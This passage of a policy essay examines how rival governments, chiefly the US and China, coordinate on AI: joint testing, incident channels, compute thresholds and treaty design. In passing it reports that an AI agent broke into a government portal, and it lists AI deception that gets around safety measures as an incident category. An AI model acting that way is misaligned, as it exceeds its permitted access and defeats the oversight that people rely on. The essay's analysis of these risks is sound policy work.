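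Governments would also have to decide who runs a joint test. In all three of the network's exercises, the institutes in charge ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of them, although both did translation, grading and analysis. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. It is unclear whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

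Friendly governments may accept someone else's test score because they have other reasons to trust one another. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to accept scores from each other's testing bodies, CAISI and CAICT, on trust. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the model, the right to publish and the lead on at least one part of the work. Their recommendation was meant for African institutes, but rivals would probably need the same conditions before they could begin testing together.

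### Results that testers cannot show

Testers often have good reason to keep some of their work secret. If they publish their questions, developers may train models on them, and if they publish a successful method of attack, criminals may copy it. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose, method and uncertainty, but not about details that would enable misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three levels of access to information about biological tests: public, limited to trusted experts, and internal only. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with other members of the network, withhold other kinds, and decide on the rest case by case.

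A discovery in December 2026 severely tested this kind of sharing. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected.

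The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Outsiders could not check the mathematics, but they now had a second government's judgement. The British and American agencies have shared secret intelligence since the 1940s, and each can judge the other by its long record.

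The American and Chinese governments have no such record with each other. If American officials privately warned China about the same weaknesses and urged it to adopt the newer standards, Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans knew how to break those standards. The American government would also have a reason to stay silent, because its spies could exploit flaws in China's encryption.

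Encryption allows a kind of proof that needs much less trust. Chinese experts could encrypt a message and give the Americans only the scrambled text to decipher. If the Americans succeeded, they would show that the weakness was real without explaining how they found it. If their method was too slow to break full-strength encryption, the two sides could use a shorter key. The demonstration would still reveal which algorithm was weak, so Chinese mathematicians would know where to look. That might not give away much, since two companies had already found such weaknesses independently.

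Something similar might work for hacking. A government could build a sealed copy of a company network, let a rival's model attack it and watch how far the model got, without seeing the model's weights. A similar test for biological weapons is much harder to imagine. To show that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, the tester would have to let the novice make one, use a harmless substitute that a sceptic could reject, or show the rival's experts the dangerous instructions.

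## How states agree on AI rules without agreeing on the danger

Rival governments can sometimes agree on an AI rule even when testing models together cannot settle their disagreement about the danger, if each has its own reason to accept the rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such bargains "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name, which examines how judges with opposing philosophies decide cases together. Some people might support a law protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, and others because a rare plant might one day yield a medicine, but they can all vote for it without settling which reason is right.

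Sunstein also described the reverse, an "incompletely specified" agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it means in practice. Almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. The Bletchley Declaration is incompletely specified because governments accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm without deciding what anyone had to do about it.

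Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that researchers who worried about present harms, such as biased software, could support some of the same policies as those who worried about much more capable AI in the future, with each camp keeping its own views. Both camps might want outside auditors to inspect AI systems, for instance, the first to catch discrimination now and the second to have inspectors in place before the systems become dangerous. Rival states are a harder case because they also suspect each other of cheating.

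An agreement without shared reasons gives little guidance when an unexpected case comes up. Suppose two voters support a law protecting a rare plant, one because it might provide medicines and the other because they believe people have duties to nature. If scientists learn to store the plant's DNA, the first voter may be happy to let it die out, while the second will object. They never had to discuss this before, and the law doesn't resolve their disagreement. Sunstein accepted that people cannot decide some cases without going further into theory. This is a serious objection to relying on such agreements for AI, where new cases arrive every few months.

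### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They announced no decisions and issued no joint statement (China-US Focus, 2024). China's foreign ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive (Global Times, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). American officials said they had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on the technology.

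The two governments seem to have come to the meeting to discuss different things. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included senior technology officials. The Chinese delegation included the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs took the difference to mean that Washington wanted a professional discussion of AI's risks, while Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States.

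Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the pledge in almost the same words.

Neither the United States nor China had to change anything to pledge that humans would stay in control of nuclear weapons. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and a government with that policy presumably has little use for a machine that can launch them in seconds. The pledge included no reason for keeping humans in control and no estimate of how likely an AI system was to start a war.

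Some cases would force states to explain why they made the pledge. Suppose an AI system that monitors satellite data warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president still decides whether to launch a nuclear attack, so a human is in control. That is enough if the pledge is meant to make a person responsible for any nuclear attack, but not if it is meant to prevent a war caused by a machine's mistake, because the president has no time to check the warning.

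Scholars at Tsinghua CISS consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and argue that both sides should also weigh AI's possible benefits there. They therefore want the two governments to identify red lines that both can accept. The Lima pledge covers only the most obvious of these.

### What the two governments wrote in September 2026

Official talks on AI risk then lapsed until May 2026. That month, Donald Trump visited China and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

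The United States and China made a deal on AI without first agreeing on the danger. In September, the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. China's leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported both reactions and the deal that followed.

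The deal began on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that American export controls on AI chips were not up for discussion.

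Xi visited the White House that week, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The Chinese account appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
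| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", which the Chinese government has kept using. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, and some of them fear that such a system could cause human extinction. The American and Chinese governments have set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but its name does not show that they now share this fear.

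Apart from the name, the texts match closely, and both governments could sign them because they contain so little. On the American side, Bessent saw the talks as a way to avoid "shared risks" and a split between the two countries' systems, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

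Xi talked about joint action against misuse and about keeping AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted AI kept "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued that the US-China dialogue should be a modest exchange of technical practice, not a negotiation. They wanted it to cover cyber threats, weapons and unreliable AI systems, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. The three excluded subjects all involve conflict over how gains and losses are divided. Leaving them out makes an agreement easier to reach, but gives the two governments little to offer each other if they later want a stricter one.

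### What was written and what was said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

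The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting is the pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the evidence for it is mostly spoken. Bessent described the pledge to CNBC the next day. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included it. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account included Xi's line about keeping AI always under human control. Xi had already used that phrase at the White House in September, so it does not show that he agreed to anything new about weapons.

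Bessent also described the pledge in different ways within one interview. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

The broadest and narrowest versions would be quite different rules. If a drone picked its own targets during a battle that a general had ordered, the broadest version would require a person to be involved each time the drone chose a target, while the narrowest would require only the general's order.

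Existing policies make the narrow reading more likely. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every target. China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons in UN talks, but its 2018 position paper defined them so narrowly that a weapon people could still switch off would not count. Each government could therefore endorse human involvement without changing its plans.

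Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. If a Chinese drone swarm attacked a ship without human direction, American officials could point only to their own Treasury Secretary's description of what Xi had accepted. The Lima pledge covers much less, but both governments wrote it down, so either can quote it to the other.

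In the same interview, Bessent said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this view and the military pledge, and he may be right.

### Nobody has said which incidents call for an alert

The incident channel has a similar gap. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be for either government to use the channel, or what each would have to tell the other.

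A hotline can work without a definition of the emergencies it is meant for. In June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set one up. Their memorandum specified the cable route and the teleprinters but did not define the "time of emergency" in which the link was to be used. The leaders decided for themselves what counted as an emergency, and first used the line in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

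Eight years after setting up the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. They only had to agree on which events either side might mistake for an attack, so they could sign while still disagreeing about which of them was the threat to peace.

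The US-China channel could develop in the same way, and the two governments would have a reason to alert each other even if they disagreed about AI's dangers. In June 2026 an agent from OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials would have trouble telling it from an attack ordered by Washington. A quick message saying that nobody had ordered it could prevent retaliation, even if the two governments feared only each other and not rogue AI. But the Chinese government would have to believe the message, and Washington would send the same one if it had ordered the attack.

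Other incidents would be harder to agree on. The essay that GCSP republished offers a list for a standard definition, which includes theft of a model's weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and deception that gets around safety measures. It suggests reporting within about 72 hours, the same window as in New York's law on frontier models. That list suits a company reporting to its own government. Between rivals, each item raises the question of who benefits from the report:

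- **Theft of weights.** The American government would probably suspect China first, and would hardly want to tell the suspect what it had noticed.
- **A dangerous test result.** Nothing has gone wrong yet, and a warning would reveal how capable the model is.
- **Deception.** Laboratories see some of this in tests all the time, so the governments would need to agree on how much is alarming.

The original American proposal covers incidents that count as national security events. It avoids these problems by letting each government apply its own threat assessment. China might then expect alerts about political content that the United States would treat as free speech. Health officials, by contrast, work from four agreed questions.

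Even a clear trigger for a call would not guarantee that the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The two governments had agreed to have a channel without agreeing on its purpose. American officials wanted it most when relations were worst, while Chinese officials treated a conversation as something the other side had to earn.

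### Laws that grew alike without a treaty

Countries' rules can also become more alike without negotiation between governments, a process political scientists call policy convergence. The clearest example for frontier models is the training-compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model before extra duties apply. The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

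| Law or order | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023, since rescinded) | 10²⁶ | Developers report to the US government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Developers assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Developers report serious incidents |
| South Korea's AI law and decree (in force 2026) | About 10²⁶, with other criteria | Developers assess and manage risks |

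GCSP also lists a draft bill in the US Congress with a similar threshold, and a tier for advanced systems in China's TC260 framework. The essay does not identify the Chinese provision, so the evidence for China is weaker than for the others.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, but Californian law does not class it as a frontier model.

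A tenfold difference matters a great deal to a company, but it is small given how little the governments had agreed on. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the reasons for using compute. More compute tends to make models more capable, and officials can measure it fairly easily because it depends on physical chips from a small number of suppliers. Compute works as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

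Regulators can use a compute threshold to filter models without saying what the danger is. A European official worried about manipulation and a Californian one worried about biological weapons can both use the number of training operations to decide which models to examine, then impose different duties. A government with a particular harm in mind may set a different threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, Biden's order set the threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general one.

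In 2023, outside estimates put the best models slightly above 10²⁵ operations, so the European threshold of 10²⁵ covered the leading models of the time, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ covered only their successors. Nobody calculated that models become dangerous at either number. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to coordinate often settle on whichever option stands out, as a round power of ten does. Later lawmakers could copy an existing threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same figure as Biden's order, and SB 53 kept it.

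Most governments could also adopt the threshold without imposing much on their own industry, because few countries outside the United States and China have a company that could train a model of that size. The similarity of these laws is therefore poor evidence of whether governments would accept a limit that harmed their industry.

### Why a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a late-2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, using about 5 × 10²³ operations three years later. That is some twenty times below even the European threshold.

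Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A government relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world, and outsiders might have assumed that the threshold covered them.

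The July 2026 essay that GCSP republished recommends an international threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence of unusual abilities and reviewed as algorithms improve. If a model had to meet both conditions, the threshold would have left out most of that year's Claude models.

Lawmakers expected the threshold to need changing. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU, Biden's order and SB 1047 all gave an official body the power to revise it, and that some researchers want a review every couple of months. But how a government wants to revise the threshold depends on why it adopted it. A government that wanted to catch dangerous models will want to lower it as training becomes more efficient, while one that wanted to spare small companies may want to raise it as chips become cheaper and more companies cross it. They could agree on 10²⁶ because they did not have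 to choose between these aims.

Governments could use a test of what a model can do instead of a compute threshold, and the test would go out of date more slowly. They would then have to decide which abilities to test for, and so which dangers matter. The American order of June 2026 switched from compute to ability, but the only ability it covers is hacking.

Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only the computing power used for a model's initial training, or also the computing power used to improve it afterwards and to run it. A model that reasons for an hour before answering uses much of its computing power after training ends. Two countries can therefore write the same number into law but apply it to different models if they count differently.

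### Why a costly limit may need a shared belief

Researchers who propose treaties to restrict frontier AI usually assume that states already agree on the danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes a hypothetical treaty in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke assumes that these states consider the risk from AI comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that beliefs this strong explain why states accepted nuclear inspections that they might otherwise have rejected as expensive and intrusive.

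States that disagree about the danger can still agree on measures that cost very little. In the earlier example of a disaster that would cost each state 10, a rule costing 3 was worth signing only for a state that put the chance of disaster above 30%. If inspections cost another 1, that threshold rises to 40%. Suppose a hotline costs each state 0.01 and would prevent one disaster in twenty. Its expected benefit is 10 × 0.05 × the probability of disaster, so it is worth having for any state that puts that probability above 2%. A state at 3% and a state at 60% would both install the hotline, but only the second would accept the rule.

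A limit that requires sacrifice also has to last. Each state is tempted to cheat or leave whenever its fear fades, and the temptation grows with how much it is giving up. A hotline does no harm if nobody uses it for ten years, but ten years without incident under a cap on AI would lead companies and voters to ask what they had lost.

Finke's assumption is reasonable for designing a treaty, but an argument that starts from it cannot show that shared belief has to come first. Finke supports the assumption by pointing out that leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war, and that any government willing to negotiate such a treaty would probably share their view. But the signatories do not run either government, and in September 2026 each government dismissed similar warnings as a plot to help the other.

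People who strongly believe in the danger have not agreed on a number either. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Governments that disagree about the danger have chosen numbers within a factor of ten of each other. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the proposals would stop companies from building larger models on their own, while the laws mostly require paperwork. But it shows that people can strongly believe in the risk and still disagree about where to set the threshold.

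The proposals also differ over whether a model has to be proven dangerous or proven safe. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, recommends designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to prove that their models are safe. Because today's tests are immature, the first approach might allow most frontier models and the second might forbid them. Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose a network of AI safety institutes that could pause development when risks are "unacceptable", and its members would need to agree on what that word meant.

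Ending a limit may require even more agreement than starting one. If one state signs because it fears losing control of AI and another because it fears mass unemployment, they could disagree once researchers find a reliable way to keep AI under control. The first state would want to lift the limit, and the second would see no reason to. Finke argues that parties can set a good condition for relaxing a treaty only if they agree on why they signed it. None of the nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties in Finke's survey set out conditions for ending the whole treaty.

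Finke's own recommendation leaves this question open for a while. The limit would run for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out when development could safely continue. Any state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Even a treaty among governments that strongly believe in the risk would therefore begin with some of the reasons for it unsettled.

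States have sometimes accepted arms limits that required large sacrifices, even though they feared each other more than any common danger. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, also in Finke's survey, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap or cancel dozens of battleships. Britain could not afford another building race, the US Congress did not want to pay for one, and Japan was spending about a third of its budget on its navy. Each government had a strong reason to sign, and they could agree without sharing the same reason.

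The Washington Naval Treaty lasted until the end of 1936, and its problems resemble those of designing a compute threshold. It restricted the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build cruisers of just under 10,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed. Japan had accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States to save money. By 1934 its leaders cared more about equality than savings, and they gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty.
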